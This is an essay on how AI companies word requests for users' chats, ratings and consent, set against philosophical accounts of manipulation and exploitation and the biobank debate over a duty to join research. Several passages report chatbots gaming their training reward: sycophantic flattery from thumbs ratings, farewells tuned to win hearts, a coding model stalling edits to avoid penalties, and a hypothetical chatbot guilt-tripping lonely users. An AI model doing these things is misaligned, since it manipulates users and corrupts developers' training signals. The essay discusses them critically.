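# Appeals to duty, community and science when AI systems ask users for data, feedback or consent

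## What AI companies ask of users, and how the asking is worded

OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, has a setting labeled "Improve the model for everyone". While it is on, OpenAI may train its models on the user's conversations. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* explains that the setting is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts. Users who turn it off keep all their saved chats.

The label gives people a reason to leave the switch alone, that others will benefit, but mentions neither training nor conversations. A request that gives benefit to others as the reason to comply is a prosocial appeal. Charities and blood banks have long made such appeals, and AI companies now use them to ask for conversations, ratings or permissions. The reason may be a good one. If shared chats do make a widely used tool safer, people may want to know that before they decide. The same words can also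 act as moral pressure, which is influence that makes refusal feel guilty, selfish or shameful. Whether a prosocial appeal gives people a good reason to say yes or presses them into a choice they would not otherwise make depends largely on what the company wants, how it uses what it gets, and who is asking.

### Data, feedback and consent

A contribution is the data, feedback on answers, or consent to a use of data that the asker wants from the user. Settings pages tend to group these together, though companies use them differently.

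The data is mainly users' conversations, along with any files they upload. Developers train a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it produces the text they want, and they can use chats for this training. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta used chats to train the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Software filtered the logged chats for privacy and safety, discarded messages that closely resembled others, and balanced the rest by language, conversation length and other traits. Trained annotators then read conversation histories and ranked alternative replies or rewrote poor ones. For another part of the training set, the developers had a model write new replies to users' messages and kept those that a scoring program rated highly.

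In that last step, the user's messages are the useful part of the chat, because a company can generate answers whenever it likes but needs people to supply the real questions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, makes a similar point about Composer, a model built by the coding-tool company Cursor. It says that simulating a computer for the model to practise on is much easier than simulating the person who uses it.

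Feedback is a user's judgement of an answer, such as a thumbs up, a heart or a written complaint. Developers use it in training to decide which behaviour to strengthen. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning as a process in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Users cannot score everything a model writes during training, so developers build a second model, called a reward model, to predict how users would react.

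In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Meta to estimate the probability that a chatbot's reply would earn a heart reaction. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in their million training examples. They then trained chatbots with different weights on that estimate, alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned real users to the versions. A low weight on hearts raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7%, and a higher weight raised it by 28%. Scores for helpfulness and safety slipped in both versions.

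When feedback is a choice between two answers, developers often use a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model. It gives the two answers scores *a* and *b*, and sets the probability that people prefer the first at 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)). That probability is 50% if the scores are equal and about 73% if the first answer's score is one point higher. Nie and colleagues used the model to train reward models on annotators' rankings. Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, uses the same method to produce its public leaderboard, according to its *FAQ*.

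When a company asks users for ratings to "improve" its model, it is making a prediction that can turn out wrong, because more feedback does not always help. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI blamed several changes acting together, but judged that the ratings had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour answers that agree with them.

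Consent lets a company do more with material that it often stores anyway, without adding any text or rating. In practice, giving feedback can also act as consent. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out of training rates one answer with a thumbs up or down, this may release the entire conversation for training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that when a user gives its chatbot Claude a thumbs rating, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years, detached from the user's ID, and may train on it. When someone who has turned off activity saving submits feedback on Google's Gemini chatbot, the company collects the last 24 hours of chats, including uploads, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

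Permission settings also have limits in time and scope. A Claude user who withdraws permission stops future training runs from using stored chats, but Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* says the data stays in models already trained and in runs already under way. OpenAI's coding tool Codex has a separate switch for the contents of a user's coding environment. In sessions of Daybreak, an OpenAI access programme for sensitive security work, the company may use what people type to improve its models even when "Improve the model for everyone" is off.

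### Valuable in bulk, negligible one by one

Companies want these contributions partly because better products keep customers. Meta's character chatbots went through eight versions after their public launch, and seven of them raised engagement over the previous version in week-long tests, with engagement depth rising by as much as 19.4%. Han and colleagues found that new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. This correlation may only reflect that people who already like a product give more hearts, but it was one of Meta's reasons for choosing hearts as the training signal.

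Data can also be part of what a buyer pays for. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, bought Cursor in 2026 for $60 billion in stock, according to Channel Insider's *SpaceX Completes $60 Billion Acquisition of AI Coding Startup Cursor*. Semafor's *SpaceX wins big with Cursor* said Cursor's large stock of data would help Grok compete with Anthropic and OpenAI. The price also covered Cursor's product, staff and customers, so it doesn't show what the data alone was worth. Arena sells what users contribute more directly, by offering companies evaluations of their models that draw on judgements visitors give for free.

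Still, any one person's chats contribute little to the model. Each training cycle for Composer starts from billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of user interactions, and Jackson and colleagues call the signal noisy and say that seeing progress takes large batches. In their tests, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%. Suppose a programmer supplies 20,000 tokens to a cycle of two billion, or one part in 100,000. Even if that cycle produced the whole gain and every token counted equally, the programmer's share would be about 0.00002%, too small for any company's test to detect. Meta's trials of the heart-trained chatbots used at least a million prompts per version to compare them.

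The arithmetic is crude, and some people contribute more than average. Meta discards near-duplicates, which favours unusual messages over repeated requests for things like birthday poems, so a speaker of a rare language may well add more than most. A tiny improvement might also matter in total if it reaches hundreds of millions of users. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a tiny share in a large good gives anyone a reason to act. But the figures do rule out the idea that one person's refusal will make a model noticeably worse.

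### Duty, community and science

Appeals to the benefit of others take three main forms. An appeal to duty treats the contribution as something the user owes, perhaps because the user has gained from other people's contributions or because sharing would prevent harm. An invented example is "Other people's chats made this assistant safe for you. Now do your part." AI companies seldom put it so bluntly. The closest real wording is in Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), which asked users to let the company train on their chats in part to "strengthen our safeguards against harmful usage like scams and abuse". Anthropic did not tell users that they owed it anything, but many people think they have some duty to help protect others from fraud.

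An appeal to community asks users to contribute as members of a group. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, announced that from 24 April 2026 it would train on interactions with its Copilot assistant unless users opted out. It said it needed data from "developers like you" and thanked participants for helping to build tools that "serve the entire developer community". It also told them that their contributions "make a meaningful difference". "Your contributions" can mean those of all Copilot users together or those of the individual reader, and the figures from Cursor and Meta support the claim only in the first sense. ChatGPT's "for everyone" and Google's request to use audio recordings "to improve Google services for everyone" widen the community to include all people.

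A company that appeals to science promises knowledge as the benefit. Arena tells visitors that it may use and share their conversations to "advance the development of reliable AI", and that it collects their prompts "for research purposes" even in modes where no vote counts towards the leaderboard. When the site was called LMArena, its slogan was "Prompt. Vote. Advance AI." Readers can check part of this claim because Arena publishes some of its voting data for researchers to use. Arena may also use the same conversations in private evaluations with model developers, so visitors who vote to help science also supply a business with data.

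Real requests often combine these appeals. Anthropic's announcement promised both "better models for all users" and protection from scams, and Arena mentions supporting "our community" and reliable AI in the same sentence.

### Who does the asking

Most of these examples are interface text that a company wrote in advance for a label, pop-up or announcement. Large groups of users see the same words, and an outsider can screenshot and examine them.

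A chatbot can also ask in the middle of a conversation, just after helping with a bereavement or a broken program, and fit the request to what the user has told it. It might say, "I'm glad that helped. If you rate this answer, I can do better for the next person going through a divorce." The company need not have written or intended such a line. When Han and colleagues trained their chatbot too heavily on heart reactions, it began closing its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!", because users tended to give hearts to such farewells. Cursor's model Composer learned in training that it would not be penalized for code it did not write, so it asked clarifying questions to put off risky edits, and Cursor had to change the reward. Neither model made a prosocial appeal, but both cases show that training on user reactions can change what a chatbot asks for without any designer choosing the words.

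The third kind of request comes from an outside party that works through someone else's chatbot. Gemini's Canvas feature lets people build and share small apps, and Google warns that an app's creator can see whatever users enter and can save it elsewhere. For example, a patient group could build a symptom diary there and ask people to fill it in "for research". Users would then have to judge both the company that runs the chatbot and the group that keeps their answers, but might notice only the company. Arena is also an outside party, since it gathers votes on models that other companies have built.

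### Defaults and dark patterns

The wording of a request matters less if the user never reads it. The default setting applies unless the user changes it, and sharing is on by default under opt-out and off by default under opt-in.

Consumer chatbots usually train on users' chats unless users opt out. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that Stanford researchers compared 28 privacy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found that all six companies trained on chats by default, some without offering an opt-out. Barrett's *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (2026) reports that most major chatbots still trained on chats by default in September 2026. Shape of AI's *Data ownership*, an entry in a catalogue of AI interface designs, describes the usual request as a short line about improving models for everyone's benefit,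 next to a switch that is already on. It names the design company Figma as an exception because Figma set the switch to off when it announced its AI features in 2024. Business customers generally get the opposite default. For example, OpenAI does not train on their content unless they opt in.

Some designs fall between the two. Wheeler's (2025) *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* records that Claude moved from opt-in to opt-out in 2025. Anthropic presented the change as giving users a choice, and existing users did have to make a selection in a pop-up by 8 October to keep using Claude. Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI* reports that new users were asked at sign-up, with the training option already on. Someone who clicks straight through such a screen has formally made a decision, even if they never considered the question.

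A dark pattern is an interface design that steers users into choices that serve the provider and that users might not make if they were informed and free to choose. One variety, guilt-shaming, words a choice so that declining reflects badly on the user. For example, a prompt might offer the buttons "Yes, help others" and "No, I only think of myself". GitHub did not do this in its announcement, and told those who would rather not take part "that's fine too".

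It is harder to say whether a plain switch with a generous-sounding label is a dark pattern when it is on by default, though researchers have criticised ChatGPT's on this ground. It is easy to show that the setting serves the provider, but hard to show what informed users would choose. Counting the accounts with the switch on cannot settle this, because the count doesn't distinguish people who read the label and agreed from people who never opened the menu.

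## When an appeal to conscience counts as manipulation

A company can get people to click by informing them, misleading them or making them feel bad about refusing. Philosophers disagree about which of these methods count as manipulation. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion. Its list of everyday tactics that people call manipulative includes making someone feel guilty.

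Knowing whether an appeal is manipulative isn't enough to decide whether the user's consent is valid or the bargain is fair. For example, a company might ask honestly but offer a poor bargain, or trick someone into accepting a good one.

In the plain version of a hypothetical request, a chatbot company truthfully tells users, "Shared chats help us fix mistakes that affect other users. We also use them to build products we sell." The buttons read "Share" and "Don't share". The exaggerated version changes the first sentence to "Your chats will protect thousands of people from harm." The shaming version changes the refusal button to "No, I don't care about other users." The trimmed version leaves out the sentence about products.

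### Four accounts of manipulation

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The worry is that someone else's plan shapes a decision that the person believes is wholly her own. If she knew about the plan, she could weigh it like any other consideration.

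In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) describes manipulation as leading someone astray by pulling any of three "levers": beliefs, desires and emotions. Each has its ideals. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should fit the situation and draw attention to things in proportion to their importance. An influencer acts manipulatively when he tries to move someone away from these ideals as he sees them. Someone who vividly describes starving children to get a listener to give their suffering its proper weight is engaged in moral persuasion. The same speech would be manipulation if the speaker thought the listener already cared enough. *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a later paper, calls this the most influential account.

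In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015) calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently" engage people's capacity to reflect. Without that word, a friend's cheerful tone of voice would count as manipulation. The word also makes manipulation a matter of degree. One of his milder examples is a health warning that not doing something will triple a person's risk of death, when the risk would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. The warning is true, but the choice of figure is meant to frighten.

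The fourth account treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early version in a 1986 book on informed consent. They imagine a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced she needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms with him. She could have refused, though it would have been awkward. Most philosophers who write about pressure say only that it is one form of manipulation, so this account is compatible with the others.

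Applied to the invented request, the four accounts give these results:

| Version | Hidden influence | Falling short of ideals | Too little reflection | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | No | No | Hardly any |
| Exaggerated | Yes, if users can't easily check the claim | Yes, if the writer knows it is false | Yes, to the extent that it misleads | No |
| Shaming | No | Yes, if the writer thinks the guilt undeserved | Depends on how far guilt crowds out thought | Yes, though mild |
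| Trimmed | Yes, if users can't easily learn about the products | Yes, if the writer hides a fact he thinks relevant | Depends on what users already assume | No |

The exaggerated appeal is the easiest to condemn. One person's chats are a tiny part of the training data, so "your chats will protect thousands" is false even if everyone's chats together do protect people. But on Noggle's account, a copywriter who sincerely believed the claim would not be manipulating anyone, just as a person who repeats an error in good faith is not lying. Sunstein's health warning suggests how a company could exaggerate without stating anything false. If dangerous answers fell from two in a million to one in a million, "shared chats cut dangerous answers by half" would be accurate but would still mislead most readers.

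The trimmed version resembles Noggle's example of charities that collect for a good cause but don't mention that most of the money goes on overheads, including large salaries for the fundraisers. He counts the deliberate omission of relevant information as manipulation. It is less clear that users need to be told that a company wants to make money. Sunstein points out that everyone knows a car maker wants to sell cars and judges its advertisements accordingly. By that reasoning, not mentioning profit matters little on the settings page of a paid chatbot, but it matters more if a request looks like an invitation to join a research project or a charity, because readers may then assume that nobody profits.

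### Guilt that hides nothing

The accounts disagree most sharply about the shaming button. Anyone who reads it can see its purpose, so the hidden-influence account does not count it as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers such cases a serious difficulty for that account, since guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are hard to miss and are commonly called manipulative. Some philosophers have tried to repair the account by requiring that the manipulator's intention be hidden instead. The button still wouldn't count as manipulation, because the company plainly wants the chats.

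A defender of the account can accept the result. A user who notices the insult can weigh it, laugh at it or press the button anyway. If she gives in, she has acted for a bad reason, but the decision was still hers. The position is consistent, but it assumes that people notice what is happening in the second or so they spend on a pop-up. Someone who clicks "Share" out of a faint discomfort she never examines is closer to the hidden case than the open one.

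On Noggle's account, whether the button is manipulative depends on whether its designer thinks people who refuse deserve to feel guilty. If refusing were seriously wrong, making someone feel guilty about it might not be manipulative. Part of the dispute therefore depends on whether people have a duty to contribute, which bioethicists have debated for medical research. But the button goes further than such a duty would justify. People refuse because their chats contain a client's secrets, or because they distrust the company, and many of them care about other users. A designer who knows this and uses the button anyway is trying to make them feel guilt that doesn't fit their situation. If the designer sincerely believes that everyone who refuses is selfish, the button isn't manipulative in Noggle's sense, though Noggle allows that such a person may be cruel or pushy, or may fail to respect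 other people's right to reject advice.

Sunstein thinks an influence can be manipulative even when it is disclosed. If a cinema chain announced that its previews would contain subliminal advertisements, he argues, people could still fairly object. In one of his opening cases, a father urges his adult child to visit by mentioning the years he spent raising the child and the possibility that he won't live much longer. The father conceals nothing, and everything he says may be true. Sunstein judges the appeal by whether it gives the child a fair chance to think it over. A shaming button is a weaker influence than a parent, but it also gives the user less to think about, since it contains no information about how the chats would be used or who would benefit.

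The button is easiest to classify as manipulation under the pressure account, because it makes refusing slightly uncomfortable. But many decent requests do the same. It is uncomfortable to walk past someone collecting for famine relief, and if any discomfort counted, nearly every appeal to conscience would be manipulation. Joel Rudinow, who wrote one of the earliest analyses, counted pressure as manipulation only when manipulators aim it at a weakness they suppose will leave the target unable to resist. Noggle now holds, in a 2025 book that the encyclopedia discusses, that pressure is manipulative when it gets people to act against their own better judgement. That would cover a user who thinks it unwise to share her chats but shares them to escape the insult, though not one whom the request reminds of something she already cares about.

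### Moral reasons are reasons

Defenders of prosocial appeals can say that benefit to others is a good reason to act, and often a better one than advertisers provide. A company that never mentioned it would be treating its users as people who care only about themselves. In a Kantian version of this reply, respecting people means reasoning with them, and moral reasons are among the reasons they can act on. If shared chats do help fix dangerous mistakes, it is respectful to tell users so and let them decide.

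An appeal to conscience can stir feelings without being manipulative. People who invoke the Golden Rule ask others to imagine being on the receiving end, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is hard to believe that all such appeals are manipulative. A company could describe a real fraud victim whose case exposed a flaw in its chatbot. Readers might feel sorry for the victim, and their sympathy would help them see why the flaw matters.

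This reply works well for the plain version. It doesn't excuse the exaggerated version, because a false claim about benefits supplies no reason at all, or the insult on the shaming button. It is harder to apply when a company uses a true moral reason without caring whether it is a good one. The philosopher Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", and that a bad reason may work as well as a good one. Suppose a company tests ten wordings and keeps "Help make AI safer for children" because it gets the most clicks. If the claim is true and relevant, Noggle's account gives no ground for complaint. On a rival account by Michael Klenk, influence is manipulative when the influencer disregards whether it reveals real reasons to the target. The company would then be at fault for choosing by clicks alone, even if the chosen sentence was true. Whether the appeal is manipulative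 seems to depend on whether anyone checked that the sentence was true and relevant, and would have dropped it if it wasn't.

### When consent is valid

Medical ethicists usually hold that consent is valid only if the person is capable of deciding, understands the relevant information, chooses voluntarily and actually gives permission. Most also hold that manipulation undermines consent, though they agree much less about how to recognise it. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) gives the standard medical example of tricking a patient into a procedure he would otherwise have refused.

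Still, manipulation and invalid consent are separate faults. On Noggle's account, manipulation depends on what the influencer is trying to do, so an attempt counts even if it fails, whereas the validity of consent depends on the person who gives it. A user might read the exaggerated version, disbelieve it, and share her chats because she likes the product. The company tried to manipulate her, but it still has her permission. If instead an honest engineer overestimates how much shared chats improve safety, and a user agrees only because of that estimate, nobody has manipulated her. But her consent is doubtful, because she misunderstood the fact that led her to agree.

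Defaults show most clearly that a company can avoid manipulating users and still lack their consent. Sunstein argues that a default is not manipulative as long as the official who sets it hides nothing. Some default is usually unavoidable, he says, and people do reject the ones they dislike when opting out is easy. He is writing about public policies such as automatic enrolment in pensions, and a company that profits from its default deserves more suspicion than a pension official. But even if a chatbot's data-sharing switch passes his test, a user who has never seen the switch has not agreed to share anything.

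It is also unclear how much manipulation it takes to invalidate consent. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulation normally leaves people to make their own choices, and so does less damage to their autonomy than critics suppose. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, argues that someone can even fall for manipulation while remaining fully autonomous, and that researchers would need to test whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy in practice.

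One reasonable test is whether the user would have refused if she had known the truth or seen a neutral button. By this test, the shaming version is a minor problem for people who meant to share anyway, but it casts doubt on the consent of those who only wanted to close the pop-up. They face much less pressure than the patient in the 1986 example, who depends on her doctor. But a user who changes her mind can't remove her chats from models already trained, which is a reason to expect the company to take more care before it treats a hurried click as permission.

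### Can good will be exploited?

To exploit someone, in the sense relevant here, is to take unfair advantage of them, which need not involve harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on exploitation notes that an exploitative deal can leave both sides better off than before, and that most philosophers would say such a deal is exploitative because it is unfair. The entry also quotes Joel Feinberg's definition, which is broader than most. In his view, exploiters use some characteristic of another person for their own gain, and they can do so even if that person is unharmed and consents freely.

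On that definition, a person's good will can clearly be exploited. The philosopher Allen Wood gives a narrower account in *Exploitation* (1995). He says that exploiters make use of people by taking advantage of a vulnerability, and that doing so is not wrong by definition. Kindness can be a vulnerability in this sense because it makes certain requests harder to refuse. A person who takes harm to strangers seriously can't dismiss a plea about scam victims as easily as an indifferent person can. Appeals to conscience will therefore tend to collect more from conscientious people, while everyone gets the improved chatbot. If sharing reduces privacy, the kindest users will lose more of it than others.

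The philosopher Greenspan discusses the scene in which Tom Sawyer, who has to whitewash a fence, pretends to enjoy it so much that his friends do the work for him and even pay him for the chance. Nobody is harmed, but the pretence makes it manipulation. If Tom instead told his friends that the street would look better with a clean fence, that painting it was his job, and that he would rather be playing, he would be at worst a little cheeky, and friends who still picked up a brush would be doing him a favour.

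An essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) makes a similar point about prices. John is about to leave the country and sells a possession to a friend for €150, knowing he could get more elsewhere. The price is unfairly low, but he fully consents to it, and according to the essay, it is hard to say that the friend exploits him. People sometimes accept a low price out of generosity, so their reason for accepting it matters.

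When chatbot users share their chats for free, each can give up very little while the company gains a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that a fair price for a year of someone's chats is $2, and that 50 million users share theirs for nothing. Each user gives up $2 and the company saves $100 million. Few people would feel wronged over $2, especially if the chatbot is free, and many would gladly give that much to make it safer. But they mean to help other users. If the company mostly uses the chats to keep people talking for longer, or to sell subscriptions, they are supporting something they never chose to support. The claim "Shared chats help others" might still be true, because some of the benefit does reach other people.

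A request that is true, harmless and open about the company's gain is hard to call exploitative, even if the company gains far more than the user. The charge becomes stronger as less of the benefit reaches the people named in the appeal, and as fewer users realise this. Even then, it assumes that unfairness explains what is wrong with exploitation. Ferguson argues in *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* that this common view cannot be sustained. If he is right, critics would need to show more than a very unequal split of the benefits.

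### Chatbots that learn to ask

In the examples so far, a person wrote the request. Suppose instead that a company trains a chatbot to get as many ratings as it can, and the chatbot starts falsely telling lonely users, "Other people are counting on your feedback," though no employee wrote or wanted that sentence. This example is invented, but Meta's chatbot trained on users' heart reactions learned its loving farewells in much the same way.

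Noggle and Sunstein both require intention. Sunstein notes that cold weather changes what people do without making them reflect, but he thinks it is useful to reserve the word "manipulation" for deliberate acts. On their accounts, the chatbot's sentence is manipulation only if the chatbot or someone at the company has the relevant intention. It is hard to say whether a language model can have intentions, but some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a written plan to make the user feel guilty would look much like an intention.

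Other philosophers think a person can manipulate someone without consciously intending to. Kate Manne describes a woman whose extravagant gifts make her neglectful relatives feel guilty, though she doesn't consciously mean them to. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to want a certain result and be reckless about how one gets it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several options for machines. Philosophers could drop the requirement of intention, or say that technology manipulates only in a looser sense. They could also follow Klenk and look for a lack of concern about how the influence works, or trace the fault to a designer who took too little care.

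The last two options suit chatbots best because they rest on things outsiders can check, such as what the company rewarded and whether it looked at how the model was earning its ratings. Intentions are much harder to establish. Noggle says that to know whether someone acted manipulatively, we must know what that person thought it appropriate for the other to feel. He therefore recommends that people examine their own motives, and has little faith in blame or punishment. The problem is worse in a company, where the person who wrote a request may believe it while the manager who approved it does not.

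A chatbot's appeal may also carry more weight than a line on a settings page. Krook argues that the risk of manipulation is especially high when a chatbot serves a company's profits while the user is looking for emotional support. He cites a study in which some people still thought they were talking to a human after the chatbot was identified as a machine. Guilt about letting down a friend is a strong motive, and a user may feel similar guilt towards a chatbot that has just helped her through a bad night.

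Whether anyone intended the manipulation makes little difference to the user. If a sentence misleads her about what her rating will do, her consent is just as doubtful and the exchange just as unfair whether a copywriter or a training process produced it. Intention matters mainly for deciding whom to blame. A company can plead ignorance at first, but once its staff have read the transcripts and decided to keep rewarding the model for ratings it gets through guilt, the appeal to guilt is their choice.

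## The biobank debate over a duty to take part in research

If people have a duty to share their data with others, an appeal to conscience may simply remind them of it. Bioethicists have long debated whether people have such a duty towards medical research. Much of the debate now concerns biobanks, which store blood, saliva or tissue, along with information about the donors, for later research.

HUNT, a large example from the Norwegian county of Nord-Trøndelag, has invited every adult in the county to take part about once a decade for forty years. Its database covers 230,000 people, according to a University of Oxford notice of a talk about the study. Participants answer a questionnaire, take optional medical tests and give blood. Ursin and Solberg (2009) note in *The Health Dugnad* that participants get a brief health check but no personal results from the biobank research.

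AI training resembles biobank research in that each person adds very little to a collection that is valuable because of its size, most of the benefit goes to other people, and nobody can list all the uses when people are asked to contribute. The two are most alike when the tissue is left over from an operation. The hospital already has the tissue, much as a chatbot company already has its users' chats, and needs only permission to use it for something else.

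### Arguments for a duty

Harris (2005), in *Scientific Research Is a Moral Duty*, gave two arguments. The first is that people who can prevent serious harm without an unreasonable burden on themselves ought to do so, and share responsibility for the harm if they don't. Disease causes serious harm, and relieving it often requires research, so people ought to support research and sometimes take part in it. The second is that nearly everyone alive has benefited from vaccines, antibiotics and other results of past research, and those who accept such benefits but contribute nothing are unfairly free riding.

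Harris thought these arguments obviously covered biobanks, as long as there were safeguards against misuse, because giving a sample is easy and carries little risk. He compared taking part in research to jury service and argued that a state could in principle be justified in making participation compulsory, though he did not recommend that.

In *Rethinking research ethics* (2005), the bioethicist Rosamond Rhodes objected to the central place of informed consent in research rules and wanted society to require everyone to take part in some study at regular intervals. BioEdge's *Are we morally obliged to participate in research?* describes a version in which people would choose a project from a national website and do one period of "research service" every ten years. In *When Is Participation in Research a Moral Duty?* (2017), Rhodes argues that people who eagerly accept the benefits of research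 but exempt themselves from taking part treat themselves as more deserving than others.

Schaefer, Emanuel and Wertheimer, in *The Obligation to Participate in Biomedical Research* (2009), agreed that there was a duty but rejected both of Harris's arguments. They thought a general duty to do good would demand far too much and would not single out research from other good causes. They objected to the free-riding argument because a patient who joins a trial does not reduce the number of blood tests others in it must have, whereas a resident who pays his share of the cost of a speed hump reduces what his neighbours must pay.

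They argued instead from the economist's idea of a public good. One person's use of a public good leaves just as much for everyone else, and it is impractical to keep anyone from using it. Clean air is an example, and so is published medical knowledge. People can enjoy such goods without contributing, so they tend to contribute too little. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Medical research produces knowledge that is a public good and benefits everyone.
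2. It cannot do so without people who take part.
3. People ought to do their fair share to support a public good of this kind, if it benefits them more than their contribution costs them.
4. So people ought to take part in research unless they have a good reason not to.

A driver whose catalytic converter has worn out should replace it on the same grounds, even though this won't make anyone else's converter cheaper. A heavy burden or a sincere religious objection can override the duty, and nobody has to join every study. The duty also doesn't replace consent. If Robert has often lent Samantha his tools, she may owe it to him to lend hers, but he still needs her permission to take them.

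Schaefer and colleagues also wanted to change how researchers recruit. Advertisements that call participants "everyday heroes" imply that taking part is more than anyone could expect. They preferred the language of recycling campaigns, such as "do your part". Their argument is the best available defense of such wording in a chatbot.

### What the critics say

In *Participation in biomedical research is an imperfect moral duty* (2007), Shapshay and Pimple accept that research is an important good, but argue that Harris has shown only an imperfect duty, which leaves people free to decide when, where and how they help others. On this view, someone who tutors children does nothing wrong by turning down a biobank.

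Schaefer and colleagues reply that good deeds in one area don't cancel duties in another, just as a large gift to charity doesn't excuse anyone from recycling. But this assumes that research is a separate area with its own duty, which the critics deny. Chan and Harris (2008), in *Free Riders and Pious Sons*, say there is an obligation to support all sorts of public goods. There are a great many of these, and nobody has time to do much for every one, so people still have to choose which to support.

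Another objection, made by Iain Brassington in *John Harris' argument for a duty to research* (2007), is that patients aren't free riders because they already pay for medical benefits through taxes or insurance. Chan and Harris answer that a person who pays 50p for a £10 ride has paid something but not enough. They add that research needs more than money, and that swimmers who have paid for a lifeguard still ought to help someone who is drowning if the lifeguard wanders off.

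The strength of this answer depends on whether research is short of participants. Schaefer and colleagues thought it was, citing an estimate that raising the share of cancer patients who join trials from 5% to 10% would cut the usual time to complete a study from about four years to one. That looks optimistic, since doubling recruitment should only about halve the wait, but slow recruitment does delay trials. Ursin and Solberg point out that modern societies run on a division of labour, in which people constantly benefit from work they have no part in. We don't usually think that benefiting from work, such as by eating bread, creates a duty to help do it.

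People also never agreed to the bargain. They were vaccinated as children, and any doctor they see will use research-based medicine. Harris replies that few would be willing to give up the benefits of future research. That is true, but it would be harsh to make people refuse antibiotics to show that they haven't accepted an obligation. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Ursin and Solberg quote via Daniel Callahan, doubted that there was a debt. He thought people had obligations to preserve the goods they already enjoyed, but further progress was optional unless present conditions were intolerable.

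The most important objection for AI companies is about profit. Schaefer and colleagues say that drug companies sponsor three-quarters of biomedical research. They reply to the objection that patents expire, that knowledge of a drug's effects is public even while the drug is under patent, and that a private company can supply a public good. Harris is more cautious, saying that the duty to take part "is not a duty to enable industry to profit from moral commitment" and that any arrangement based on his argument must share the benefits. Rhodes concedes in a note that her argument describes a just society in which everyone shares in what research produces, and that it may not apply as it stands to people without fair access to medical care.

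The Center for Genetics and Society's *Moral Obligations For Thee But Not For Me?* makes the complaint more sharply, citing researchers with financial ties to a company who said little in print about a cancer risk that had seriously worried government reviewers. It suggests that their duty to report such evidence mattered more than whether ordinary people should be "guilt-tripped" into trials. This doesn't refute the public-good argument, but that argument depends on researchers publishing their results, including those that hurt the sponsor.

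### Gifts to whom?

Recruiters speak of gifts more often than duties. The idea of participation as a gift owes much to Richard Titmuss, whose 1970 book *The Gift Relationship* compared blood donation in Britain, where donors were unpaid, with the United States, where many people sold their blood. He thought that unpaid giving to strangers helped hold a society together, and that a market in blood would weaken it. According to *What does engagement mean to participants in longitudinal cohort studies?*, researchers later borrowed his idea to explain why people join long-running health studies and give samples.

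Someone who gives a gift normally has no claim to payment or to a say in how it is used. That seems reasonable when a pint of blood goes to a patient, but less so when a sample goes to a company that can profit from it for decades, because whoever asks for the gift may then gain the most. Hayden's *Taking as Giving* describes how the old assumption that participants act from altruism, and so need only token payment, came to look lopsided as researchers, companies and universities made growing profits. Patient groups, lawyers and others began to call for benefit-sharing, which would guarantee participants some return.

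In 2011 the sociologists Richard Tutton and Barbara Prainsack compared UK Biobank, a publicly backed collection of samples from half a million people, with 23andMe, an American company that sold DNA tests and later went bankrupt. UK Biobank appealed to altruists who would give for the sake of future patients, while 23andMe appealed to "enterprising" people who valued choice and wanted to learn about themselves and look after their own health. 23andMe also invited its customers to answer questions for its research. *The Gift of Spit* (2013) argues that critics of this research had focused on privacy, unrepresentative samples and unreliable answers, and neglected questions about the business itself.

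Chatbots often mix the two approaches. A user signs up as a customer for help with her own work, then finds a setting worded as if she were a donor. Customers can be generous too, and their contributions are sometimes used in research. *Genome-wide association analyses of chronotype in 697,828 individuals*, a study of why some people are early risers, combined data from UK Biobank participants and 23andMe customers. But a customer has less reason than a blood donor to assume that what she gives will go to someone in need.

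### How ethics committees treat an appeal

The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of principles for research on people, puts the interests of participants above those of science and society. Its 2008 version tells doctors to be especially careful when seeking consent from people who depend on them or may agree under duress. The international CIOMS guidelines warn against undue inducement, meaning payments or medical services so generous that people join a study against their better judgement.

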